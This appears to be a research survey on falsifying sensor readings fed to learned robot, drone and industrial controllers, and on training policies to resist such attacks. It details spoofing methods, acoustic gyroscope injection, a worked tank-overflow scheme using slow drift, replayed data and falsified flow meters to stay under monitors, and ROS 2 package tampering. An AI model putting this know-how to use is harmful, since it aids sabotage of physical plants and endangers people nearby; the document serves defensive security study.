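Learned policies already control walking robots outside the laboratory. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, that had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US competition in underground environments. Its developers trained it in simulation with random noise and disturbances, and it rarely failed in the field. Some robot arms now run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models are also learned policies, but developers usually train them to imitate human demonstrations, often without reinforcement learning.

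Policies trained with STL guidance have run on laboratory hardware. In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*, Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026) trained policies in a simulator that let them calculate how a small change in each action would alter a smoothed robustness value. They then ran policies on hardware in two tasks, one of which had a small drone return a ping-pong ball to a target area.

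Work on walking robots is at an earlier stage. Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues wrote STL rules for a simulated version of Google's Barkour robot, including limits on body tilt, in *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026). In a follow-up, *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), the same group used language models to propose the formulas, again in simulation. One resulting policy matched every commanded speed but used a bouncing, running gait even at 0.3 m/s, because its specification did not prescribe a gait. None of these projects is evidence that a commercial robot uses an STL-guided policy.

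### How false signals change the state estimate

A drone's flight software combines several sensors in a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the drone's position from its motion, compares the prediction with the satellite reading and corrects the estimate by part of the difference:

new estimate = predicted position + K · (reported position − predicted position)

*Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes how a false satellite signal passes through this calculation in ArduPilot, a widely used open-source flight program. For example, if K is 0.1 and the false signal places the drone 2 m too far east, the first update moves the estimate 0.2 m east. If the error persists, the estimate settles about 2 m east of the drone. The controller then corrects a deviation that does not exist, and the drone ends up 2 m west of its route.

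The effect of a satellite positioning error on an STL safety rule depends on how the drone measures distance. If the software calculates the distance to an obstacle from a map and the drone's satellite position, a position error of 2 m can change the robustness value by 2. If the drone measures the distance directly with a lidar, the value stays correct, but the error may still steer the drone towards the obstacle.

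In *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025), an attacker who could freely choose the policy's inputs made a simulated drone collide. The baseline learned controller in *ARMOR* (2025) also crashed under satellite spoofing. Taking control of a real drone is harder than making it miss its route. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) cites experiments by Sathaye and colleagues in which the attacker had to adjust the false signal in real time to take over the drone.

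Sound can disturb motion sensors. The gyroscopes and accelerometers in small machines contain a tiny mass on springs, and sound at its resonant frequency shakes the mass as if the machine were moving. *Siren Song* (2025), which demonstrated such attacks on virtual-reality and similar headsets, models the reading as the true acceleration plus a contribution from the sound. A fast vibration would normally average out, but the sensor samples it too slowly to follow it. Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026), in *Banshee*, give the resulting frequency:

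apparent frequency = sound frequency − n · sampling rate

Here n is the whole number that brings the result closest to zero. A gyroscope that takes 200 samples a second would register a 20,001 Hz tone as a 1 Hz swing, because 20,001 − 100 × 200 = 1. Whenever the swing is about to change direction, the attacker shifts the sound wave by half a cycle to keep the false rotation going the same way.

Li and colleagues used this effect on the gimbal, the motorised mount that steadies a drone's camera. The gimbal turns the camera to compensate for the false rotation, and the tracking software can then lock on to a different person. In simulation, the attack disrupted tracking in 93.6% of trials, with the software switching targets in 75.0% and losing the target in 18.6%. In bench and flight tests on a commercial drone, the attack succeeded 95.5% of the time.

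These tests are good evidence that the attack works on current hardware, but they gave the attacker considerable advantages. The attacker owned an identical gimbal and tracked the drone and both possible targets with separate sensors, and nobody else was in the scene. The most reliable version of the attack also requires a sound-emitting device on the drone. Li and colleagues suggest that long-range ultrasonic emitters or lasers could make physical access unnecessary.

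Checking a specification may not reveal that a drone's tracking software has switched to the wrong person. If the drone must always stay within 5 m of its owner, and the software has locked on to a stranger, the drone can follow the stranger at 3 m and still satisfy the specification with a robustness value of 2.

Sound may have less effect on a machine that can check one motion sensor against others. Zhang and colleagues write that sensor fusion reduces the impact of such attacks on deployed systems, and that high-power lasers have so far been used to shake gyroscopes only in the laboratory.

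Many drones also use a downward-facing camera to hold their position. The software compares successive images of the ground, a method called optical flow, and treats a shift in the image as drift. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes an attack that projects a pattern onto the ground and moves it. The software registers drift that has not happened, and the drone moves in the opposite direction to correct it.

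Light can also create a false obstacle. In *DoubleStar* (2021), researchers aimed two projectors with zoom lenses at the stereo cameras of a DJI drone. They counted an attack as successful if the drone reported an object less than 6 m away, the distance that triggers its obstacle avoidance. These optical tests are at least five years old, so they are weak evidence about current drones.

### Tests on physical robots

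Shi and colleagues attacked the ANYmal policy with a second reinforcement learning agent, rewarded for making the robot fall. This adversary could misreport the robot's orientation by up to 3 degrees and issue its own velocity commands of up to 0.5 m/s. Even without an attacker, the robot's own orientation estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor.

With errors of up to 3 degrees, the attack made both the simulated and the real robot lose their balance, but it failed on both when the limit was 2 degrees. The researchers stopped the real robot just before it hit the ground. The matching results are good evidence that the simulation had found a real weakness, but a fall at one setting and none at another does not give a failure rate. Within these limits, neither false orientation readings nor hostile commands was enough alone, so someone who could only spoof the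 sensor would have failed.

In one simulated test, an adversary that minimised the walking policy's reward did not make the robot fall. Poor walking earned negative rewards and a fall earned zero, so the adversary did better by keeping the robot upright and walking badly. In another simulated test, on a simpler policy, 1,000 trials with standard push tests caused no falls, but a learned adversary with the same maximum force made the robot fall every time.

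An STL limit on body tilt might not prevent such a fall. If the orientation reading is wrong by at most 3 degrees, a monitor would still detect that the robot is tipping over, but perhaps too late for the robot to recover.

The wheeled-robot test by Fan and colleagues compares the attack with random errors, which the SVA experiments did not do. The constrained policy received the robot's speed, its turning rate and 128 numbers that a neural network had extracted from the camera image. The attacker changed these processed values directly, as an intruder in the robot's software could, rather than trying to fool the camera.

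| Condition, bound 0.1 | Runs in which the robot left the track |
|---|---|
| no attack | 0 of 20 |
| random errors | 0 of 5 |
| demonstration-guided attack, policy hidden | 17 of 19 |

With errors bounded at 0.2, an attacker with access to the policy's gradients drove the robot off the track in all nine runs, while random errors of the same size never did. In Fan and colleagues' simulated driving and flying tasks, random errors alone had caused many violations. The physical robot's policy may tolerate random errors better because the group trained it on the robot itself, where readings are never exact, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

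This policy's safety rule limited speed and did not cover leaving the track, a serious failure that training penalised through the reward instead. The attack raised the average cost per run from 9.0% to 65.2%, but that measure also counts every step remaining in the run after the robot leaves the track. In the median run the robot lasted 93 of 300 steps, so most of the increase reflects early exits and is weak evidence of speeding.

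Attacks on robot arms have been tested in the most physical trials. The first four rows of the table come from *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) and the last two from *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026). In both papers, the attacker placed a patch with an adversarial pattern in the camera's view.

| Task | Trials per condition | Success without patch | Success with patch |
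|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 100 | 82% | 29% |
| Open a drawer | 100 | 70% | 22% |
| Stack a cube | 100 | 64% | 18% |
| Long task | 100 | 56% | 12% |
| Put a bottle into a pot | 50 | 72% | 12% |
| Move a toy tiger between bowls | 50 | 58% | 8% |

These drops are far too large to be chance. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), an adversarial object lowered the success rate by 14.3% to 18.6% even when only one camera could see it. However, all these figures measure failed tasks, and an arm that misses a bottle may do no harm. They don't measure how often an arm hit something or moved dangerously.

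### The route through software

Many robots use Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), a software layer through which programs exchange messages such as sensor readings and commands. Its security extension, Secure ROS 2, authenticates and encrypts these messages. Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Seeing is Not Believing* that if the owner installs a compromised third-party package, malicious code can change a message before Secure ROS 2 signs it, and the receiver then accepts the false message as genuine.

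In tests on a physical Franka robot arm, the attacker steered the arm by remote control while a simulator on the attacker's computer performed the expected task and supplied matching joint readings and camera images. In 100 runs with Secure ROS 2 and 100 without it, the arm made unauthorised movements every time while the monitoring display showed normal work. The attack also succeeded 87% of the time against an AI-based detector. The false position, velocity and torque readings all came from the same simulated motion, so checking them against each other would not necessarily expose the attack.

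This intruder can read and replace sensor messages at every step, as SVA assumes, and can change the readings by any amount. The policy also receives the false readings and continues to plan for the simulated arm. An STL monitor with the same inputs would score the simulated task, regardless of how the real arm moved.

But the intruder can also replace the motor commands, and someone who can steer the arm directly does not need to fool its policy. SVA is more relevant to a robot whose sensor messages are exposed but whose motor commands are better protected. Shen and colleagues also assume that whoever checks the robot has no independent sensor. A separate camera whose connection bypasses the robot's computer could show that the arm was doing something else.

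An attacker still has to get the malicious package onto the robot. Shen and colleagues examined 4,429 ready-made ROS software containers and found that those from outside the main verified publishers accounted for 7.6 million downloads, about 10% of the total. They do not claim that any of these containers were malicious.

Commercial robots have had more direct weaknesses. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) lists CVE-2025-35027, a flaw in several robots by the Chinese manufacturer Unitree that lets an attacker inject commands over Bluetooth. Another flaw, CVE-2025-2894, lets an unauthenticated attacker use Unitree's older Go1 for remote surveillance. The survey also reports that in October 2025 INCIBE-CERT, Spain's cybersecurity response centre, disclosed significant vulnerabilities in a robot that military forces use for perimeter security and reconnaissance.

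*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) found ten critical vulnerabilities in Unitree's four-legged Go2 robot, including encryption keys written into the software and a debugging interface that accepts altered firmware. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) found identical login credentials across devices and a connection that did not verify certificates, which could let an attacker intercept and modify control commands. Even so, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, call the security architecture of Unitree's G1 humanoid the most mature they have observed in commercial robotics.

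These flaws could let an intruder in, but the intruder would still have to alter the readings that reach the policy. An attacker who can replace the firmware could probably do this, because they would control the software that handles the readings, but one who can only view video could not. The attack on the Franka arm is therefore stronger evidence that false sensor messages can work on a real machine, while the Unitree flaws are stronger evidence that products on sale have been open to intruders.

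### How common is satellite interference?

Interference with satellite navigation is common in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*, and a separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, cites a more recent estimate from the tracking site GPSWise of about 900 affected flights a day. These figures measure different things, so they do not show a trend.

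Latvia's air traffic service recorded 26 cases of GPS interference in 2022, 342 in 2023, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026). The service thinks the increase is most likely connected with Russia's war against Ukraine. The 379 cases from January to April 2026 were 5% fewer than in the same months of 2025.

All of these counts concern aviation, where pilots can fall back on radar, inertial navigation and ground transmitters. They do not measure how often a learned policy received a false position or what it did next. WTOP's *Pilotos de avión alertan de un fenómeno cada vez más común* (2026) explains that military interference is usually aimed at drones and missiles, and that airliners are affected as collateral damage. A civilian drone in the same area could receive the same false signals even if it was not the target, and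 it may have fewer backup instruments than an airliner.

In the best-known incident with an uncrewed aircraft, Iran captured a US surveillance drone in 2011. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) cites the Iranian government's disputed claim that it used a cyber-attack to force the drone to land. Even if the claim is true, the case is evidence about satellite navigation and not about learned control, because neural-network flight policies were not yet in use.

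## How exposed are industrial control systems?

Reinforcement learning already controls parts of a chemical plant, a gas plant and some data centres. Each controller sets only certain valves, fans or setpoints, and most work alongside conventional safety systems. An intruder on the plant's network could still feed false readings to a controller, and would face fewer limits than a roadside attacker. They could change many values at once, by any amount, and would have minutes instead of milliseconds to choose them. No known attack on an industrial plant has involved a learned controller.

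### What the learned controllers may change

The best-documented case is a distillation column at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials in Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. A reinforcement learning policy from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of plant control systems, now sets both valves. It ran for 35 days in early 2022 without operators taking over, and Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it after almost a year of testing.

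Yokogawa trained the policy on a simulated plant. Operators then entered its suggestions by hand for six months before it received direct control. The plant kept its emergency shutoff devices and its interlocks, which prevent equipment from starting unless certain conditions hold (Yokogawa, 2022). Fixed rules also limit the policy's commands, and operators can switch the policy off. An ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

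These accounts come from the supplier and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The ENEOS manager said the policy had been running for more than four years, while *From Automation to Autonomy* (Chai, 2026) reports three years of full operation. The longer figure probably includes the field test.

Yokogawa has since applied the method to a more hazardous process. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several cooperating policies control acid gas removal, which takes carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulphide out of natural gas. The company connected the policies to the control system so that the plant's existing safety functions would still apply (Yokogawa, 2025). It reported 10% to 15% lower steam and solvent use, but the detailed evaluation was still under way.

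Cooling is the other main use. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in 2021, in which the policy sets how much air the fans supply. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,000 hours of tests in a commercial data centre in China, where a policy directly controlled fan speeds and water valves. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers live trials that DeepMind and Google ran at two facilities with Trane, a building-management company.

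| Site | What the learned controller sets | What remains outside it |
|---|---|---|
| ENEOS distillation column | two valves | command limits, alarms, interlocks, emergency shutoff, operator override |
| Aramco gas plant | acid gas removal | safety functions of the existing control system |
| Meta data centres | the airflow setpoint | the building management system and its temperature and humidity loops |
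| Data centre in China (trial) | fans and valves of up to 11 cooling units | ordinary controllers on the other units, until the policy ran all of them |
| Trane facilities (trial) | setpoints for existing controllers | those controllers, and the standard control sequence if no action is safe |
| Google data centres (2018) | cooling equipment | local checks on commands, automatic fallback, operator override |

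Sources disagree about whether Google's system belongs in this list. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) excludes it unless a primary source confirms that the controller uses reinforcement learning and not predictive control, which plans actions with a model of the system. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google server-floor controller as reinforcement learning, despite its title. The distinction matters little for sensor attacks, because both kinds of controller choose actions from sensor readings.

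None of these developers mentions STL. The ENEOS policy keeps the column level within 5% of its target, which would be easy to write as an "always" formula, but Yokogawa has not published its reward. The data-centre policy in China learned from a weighted sum of energy use and temperature penalties. Each temperature sensor in the cold aisles, which supply air to the servers, contributes a penalty that grows with its reading T:

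penalty = ln(1 + exp(T − limit))

With a limit of 25°C, a reading of 27°C gives a penalty of 2.13 and a reading of 24°C gives 0.31. The training program calculates these penalties from logged data. If someone altered the logs so that hot aisles appeared cool, the program would penalise overheating too little, and the policy could learn to save energy by letting the servers run hot.

### How an intruder can falsify plant data

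In a plant, sensor readings travel to a control system and often on to other computers, so an intruder can change them on the way, whereas an attacker outside a car usually has to fool the sensor itself. *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) describes such attacks on chemical processes, in which false measurements alter the system's behaviour without being detected. The paper adds that data-driven control makes a plant even more dependent on correct data.

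A learned controller can add another link to this chain. The ENEOS field test used an interface for OPC, a common standard for exchanging plant data. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google's system sent readings from thousands of sensors to the cloud every five minutes and received commands in return. These links are additional places where an intruder could change the readings, though they don't mean that an intruder can get in.

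The consequences depend on where the change happens, as this general scheme for a level reading shows.

| Where the intruder changes the reading | What receives the false value | What still receives the true value |
|---|---|---|
| on the link to the policy's computer | the policy | the control system, its alarms and the operators' screens |
| inside the control system | the policy, alarms and screens | safety equipment with its own sensor and wiring |
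| in the signal from a shared sensor | everything that uses this sensor | equipment that uses a different sensor |

The first position is the least dangerous, because alarms and interlocks still receive correct data. In the other two, protection depends on a sensor that the intruder cannot reach. Published accounts of the ENEOS column do not specify whether its interlocks have their own level sensor.

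With network access, an attacker using SVA can also reach every reading and calculate the false values in time, both of which are difficult elsewhere. The data-centre policy in China has about 80 inputs spread around a room. Spoofing them one by one would be very hard, but they may all pass through a single computer. The policy receives new readings only every two to five minutes, which leaves ample time for the calculation.

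The slow pace also helps defenders because operators have time to intervene, but they first have to recognise that something is wrong. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff at the ENEOS plant recall that operators phoned several times during the 35-day test to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators have since become comfortable with it, and might now mistake strange valve movements caused by an attack for another clever solution.

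### A tank that overfills

Suppose a policy controls the inlet valve of a tank that is 5 m tall. The policy aims for a level of 4 m, and the safety rule requires the level to stay below 4.5 m at all times. Every 10 minutes, the policy lets in or drains enough liquid to close half the gap between the reported level and 4 m. The level is at 4 m when an intruder starts subtracting 1.2 m from every reading.

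| Minutes | True level (m) | Reported level (m) | Reported safety value | True safety value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 2.80 | 1.70 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4.60 | 3.40 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| 20 | 4.90 | 3.70 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| 30 | 5.00 (overflowing) | 3.80 | 0.70 | −0.50 |

The tank breaks its safety rule within 10 minutes and overflows within half an hour. The reported safety value never falls below 0.70, so a monitor that uses the same reading would not raise an alarm.

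An operator would probably notice the sudden drop at the start. A patient intruder could avoid it by adding only 2 cm of error every 10 minutes. The reported level would then settle at 3.96 m, which looks almost perfect. The true level would pass 4.5 m after about four and a half hours, and the tank would overflow after a little under nine hours.

Flow meters could still expose this slower attack. In a tank with a floor area of 10 m², a 2 cm rise means that 0.2 m³ more liquid has flowed in than out. Comparing the meters with the reported level would reveal this discrepancy every 10 minutes. An intruder who could also change the inflow reading could hide the discrepancy by lowering that reading by 0.2 m³ each time.

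Replaying old data requires even less calculation. Suppose the intruder records an hour in which the level stays at 4 m and inflow equals outflow, and plays it back repeatedly. The readings are plausible because they are real measurements, and they show a steady level, so the policy leaves the valve where it is. If a customer downstream then uses 1 m³ less every 10 minutes, the level rises by 10 cm every 10 minutes and the tank overflows after 100 minutes.

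Reinforcement learning causes none of these failures, since an ordinary level controller would also overfill the tank if it received the same false readings. The SVA experiments examined the more specific question of whether an attacker can use small errors to exploit the way a trained network responds. In this example, an error of at most 0.15 m would raise the level only to about 4.15 m, which is still safe. A more complex policy with dozens of inputs might fail under such small errors, but an intruder who can write any value does not need to keep the errors small.

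A separate high-level switch that closes the inlet valve would prevent the overflow in all these cases, as long as the intruder could not reach it.

### What the safety checks would catch

Many of the protections around deployed controllers check the controller's actions but not the accuracy of its readings. Google's cloud system checks each proposed action against a list of safety constraints, and the local control system then checks it against its own. These checks should stop an extreme command, whatever caused it, but may not stop one that is within the limits but wrong for the actual conditions. For instance, a command to reduce cooling that would be reasonable for cool servers is dangerous when they are hot.

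Google's system also estimates its confidence in each action and discards actions with low confidence. This could help if false readings formed a combination absent from the network's training data. It would help less against replayed data, because the training data may include many similar readings.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that the controller in the Trane trials can always respect limits on its own actions, but can only predict whether future sensor readings will stay within their limits. If no action appears safe, it hands over to the conventional control sequence. False readings could therefore prevent a necessary handover. They could also trigger an unnecessary one, which would waste energy but probably do little harm.

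Limiting how much of the plant a policy controls is a cruder protection, but it does not depend on the readings. The operator of the data centre in China at first let the policy run only four of the 11 cooling units in a room. If false readings had misled the policy, the other seven units would have kept running under their ordinary controllers, although these might have used some of the same false data. This protection disappeared when the policy took over every unit. The operator had a financial reason to give up the protection, because energy savings rose from 14–18% with four units to as much as 21% with all 11.

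### How much has been tested?

The deployments are good evidence that learned controllers can work safely under normal conditions. Zhan and colleagues observed no temperature violations in the commercial data centre. On a small test system with 22 servers and a stricter limit, two rival learning methods did poorly on temperature safety, so the choice of algorithm matters even without an attacker. For cooling in general, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

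None of the developers' accounts describes a test with deliberately falsified readings. Yokogawa came closest by using past operating data to check what its policy would have done when problems occurred. That is a sensible test for ordinary faults, but an attacker can create combinations of readings that never appeared in the plant's history.

Research on attacks has a similar gap. *Baiting AI* (2026) argues that earlier work does not address the complexity of real industrial control processes. The DC motor is the closest to plant equipment of the systems simulated in the SVA experiments. But a motor that has to avoid two forbidden angles is a poor model of a distillation column, so its violation rates cannot be used to estimate the risk at a plant like Yokkaichi.

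False data can also do damage before a controller goes into service. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) considers an attacker who alters stored measurements that engineers later use to design a controller. The attacker can make the controller destabilise the system without knowing the design method. The altered data are hard to detect because they still form a consistent trajectory. The data-centre policy in China learned entirely from operating records, and ENEOS used plant data to build its simulator, so such records deserve the same protection as live readings.

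### What has happened in real plants

Attackers have falsified industrial readings before. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. One version recorded normal sensor values and replayed them while it manipulated the valves, so the process appeared to be running normally. In 2017, attackers used the malware Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers are supposed to shut the plant down in an emergency, and the intrusion was discovered after some of them triggered an unexpected shutdown. The attack showed that a safety system is not independent if an intruder can reach it from the rest of the network.

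More recent intruders have often needed much less skill. In April 2025, someone took over the controls of a dam in western Norway and opened a valve for about four hours. Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned that intruders had changed the water pressure at a water facility, altered the temperature and humidity in a grain silo, and manipulated a tank gauge at an oil and gas company, which set off false alarms. In December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, which interrupted communication with the sites but not their electricity production.

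All of these attacks affected conventional equipment, so they provide no evidence of how a learned policy would respond. They are strong evidence that intruders can reach industrial controls, and Stuxnet shows that intruders can hide sabotage by replaying old readings. The intruder at the Norwegian dam could operate the equipment directly, as an attacker could with the Franka robot arm, and did not need to deceive a controller. Deceiving one could still help an intruder who wants the plant's own controller to appear responsible for the damage.

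## Can training make a policy resist false readings?

Training can make a policy much harder to mislead with small errors, but it usually reduces normal performance somewhat. In one simulated driving task, it cut the average safety cost under attack from 184 per run to almost zero, while the policy earned 11% less reward. Protection was much weaker in later tests with a different attack, and no published experiment discussed here tests a hardened policy against SVA. Training also cannot help when an attacker hides a person completely, because the policy then receives the same readings as on an empty road.

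### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training rewards a policy for doing well on average with correct readings. Robust training requires it to stay safe for every observation that an attacker could present within the perturbation bound. Liu and colleagues state this requirement for constrained reinforcement learning:

maximise over π: E[ Σ γᵗ · r ] while keeping E[ Σ γᵗ · c ] ≤ d, for every attacker ν with |ν(s)ᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε

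The attacker ν turns the true state s into a false observation. The policy acts on that observation, but the reward and cost depend on what the machine actually does. For an STL-guided controller, the equivalent requirement is that the safety part of the specification has positive robustness on the true trajectory under every such attacker.

No program can try every false observation an attacker could create. Even if the attacker could only push each of PointGoal's 44 readings up or down by the full ε, there would be about 18 trillion possibilities at every step. Practical methods therefore replace the full search with one that takes less computation.

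### Smoother policies

A false reading does harm only by changing the policy's action, so one approach is to make the policy respond similarly to similar observations. During training, the program searches within the bound for the observation that changes the action most and adds a penalty for the size of that change. If a policy steers 5 degrees left at a reported distance of 3.0 m and 12 degrees right at 2.9 m, the penalty is large, and training moves the two actions closer together.

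Huan Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that an attacker can reduce a policy's performance by only a limited amount if the policy's actions vary little within the bound. But *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that methods of this kind were not robust enough against stronger attacks. The basic penalty on changes of action also treats them all alike, although a 5-degree swerve matters far more beside a wall than on open ground.

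Liu and colleagues tried the penalty on constrained policies, with mixed results. On CarRun, where a simulated car must drive fast between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit, it lowered the average cost under the maximum-cost attack from 184.0 to 13.8. On CarCircle, the cost under the same attack rose from 38.6 to 126.3. The penalty reduced normal reward by only 5% on CarRun and 2% on CarCircle.

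### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training exposes the policy to attacks while it learns. Liu and colleagues collect runs in which an attacker alters the observations, update the policy on those runs, update the attacker and repeat. They start with a small bound on these alterations and increase it gradually, because a strong attacker early in training can stop the policy from exploring.

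They point out that a policy that stays within its cost limit under the maximum-cost attacker will also do so under any other attacker with the same bound. This is true if the maximum-cost attacker finds the most harmful readings. In practice, that attacker relies on a gradient search and a learned estimate of future cost, so it can miss those readings.

The table shows their results for policies trained against the maximum-reward attacker. Each cost is the higher of the average costs under the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks.

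| Task | Bound | Cost under attack, ordinary training | Cost under attack, adversarial training | Change in normal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRun | 0.05 | 184.1 | 0.04 | −11% |
| DroneRun | 0.025 | 79.0 | 6.6 | −35% |
| AntRun | 0.025 | 120.7 | 1.6 | −15% |
| CarCircle | 0.05 | 89.2 | 2.2 | −39% |
| DroneCircle | 0.025 | 24.1 | 6.8 | −49% |
| AntCircle | 0.025 | 80.6 | 5.7 | −34% |

Cost falls sharply on all six tasks, but so does reward on most of them. In the circle tasks, the circle that earns the most reward extends beyond the safe area, so a policy that stays further from the boundary earns less reward. The figures are also average costs rather than violation rates, so a cost of 1.6 could mean a brief violation in most runs or a long one in a few.

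Adding random errors during training takes less computation but is unreliable. On CarRun, it left the cost under the maximum-cost attack almost unchanged at 183.8. On DroneRun, it lowered that cost from 79.0 to 0.04, but the maximum-reward attack still caused a cost of 33.3, so testing with only the maximum-cost attack would have made the drone seem safe.

Other methods train the attacker as a second reinforcement learning agent. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* describes this as difficult because the attacker learns from the runs of a fixed policy, but the policy keeps changing. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) cites an alternative by Zongo and colleagues, who calculate the false readings directly from the gradient of the policy's value estimate and so avoid the instability of a learned attacker.

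Much of this research measures task completion, which is a poor guide to safety. In an example from *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), a normally trained team reached one of its four goals under attack, while an adversarially trained team reached all four.

### Controller and attacker as players in a game

Adversarial training becomes a zero-sum game when both sides learn and each gains what the other loses. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues built such a game around STL in *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). One neural network controls the machine and is trained to raise the robustness value, while another controls the surroundings and is trained to lower it.

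In a cart-pole test by Bortolussi and colleagues, the attacker chose the friction of the track and the position of a moving target the cart had to follow. In 10-second simulations from 1,000 random starting states, the trained controller always kept a positive robustness value for both the pole angle and the target distance. A classical controller failed in a few cases. This is not evidence of resistance to spoofing, because the attacker changed the physical conditions and left the readings correct. They claim no worst-case guarantee and suggest adding a shield.

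Bortolussi and colleagues use a weighted sum of the robustness values of the separate requirements as their training score. This avoids the shadowing problem, but as with Singh and Saha's smoothed score, the total can be positive even when a requirement is broken. They therefore check each requirement separately in their final tests.

The attacker's score also affects what the controller learns to resist. An attacker trained to lower the plain robustness value of a goal-and-safety specification could learn only to keep the robot from its goal, as reward-lowering attacks do. The controller would then practise against delays instead of collisions. Scoring the attacker only on the safety part of the formula would avoid this.

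Also in 2020, Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic modelled an attacker who tampers with a robot's actuator commands and knows both its controller and its intrusion detector. The attacker tries, without being detected, to stop the robot from completing its task. They wrote both sides' aims in linear temporal logic, a related language in which formulas are only true or false, and used reinforcement learning to solve the resulting game. Unlike most robust training, their approach includes stealth in the attacker's aim, but it addresses false commands rather than false readings.

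Solving the game would give the controller a strategy that holds against every attacker in the model, but neural networks that train against each other may never reach that solution. *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Leung and Pavone, 2022) describes a common version of this training, in which a search finds cases that violate the formula and the network retrains on them until the search finds no more. The paper notes that this generally improves performance but gives no formal guarantee, so its controller continues to adjust itself during operation when it predicts a violation.

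### Do the defences work against other attacks?

A policy can learn to resist the attack it trained against and still fail under another. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence against errors that build up over time. In its attack, the error added to the readings can change by only so much from one step to the next, and this limit grows during the run.

Their defence calculates a range of actions for each state, without training an attacker. The range covers the actions that the policy might take for any observation within the bound. A network then learns to estimate the future cost if the policy always takes the worst of these actions, and training keeps this estimate below the limit. Two further conditions on the rewards are meant to make their sequence harder for an attacker to predict.

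The table compares ordinary training, the older adversarial training against the maximum-cost attacker, and TCRL. The first three cost columns are for the maximum-cost attack, and the last three are for Xu and colleagues' attack.

| Task | Ordinary | Older defence | TCRL | Ordinary, new attack | Older defence, new attack | TCRL, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 76.4 | 8.6 | 15.6 | 75.4 | 25.3 | 3.8 |
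| BallRun | 10.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 241.5 | 29.3 | 1.6 |
| CarCircle | 25.6 | 2.7 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| CarRun | 282.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 30.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

On every task, TCRL has the lowest cost under the new attack, but the older defence does better under the maximum-cost attack. Xu and colleagues' attack does less damage than the maximum-cost attack to ordinary policies on three of the four tasks and to TCRL policies on all four, although they call it "worst-case". TCRL's main advantage over the older defence may be that it loses less normal reward, 7% to 17% compared with 6% to 31%.

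The published formula for training the cost network also takes the minimum over the possible actions, but the definition of the worst case requires the maximum. This may be a misprint, because the cost constraint evidently helps. Removing it raised the cost on BallRun from 1.6 to 27.6.

An independent test is less encouraging. In their study of demonstration-guided attacks, Fan and colleagues attacked hardened policies that Liu and colleagues had released. These are the average costs at a bound of 0.10:

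| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Against the maximum-reward attacker | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Against the maximum-cost attacker | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| With random errors | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Smoothness penalty | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
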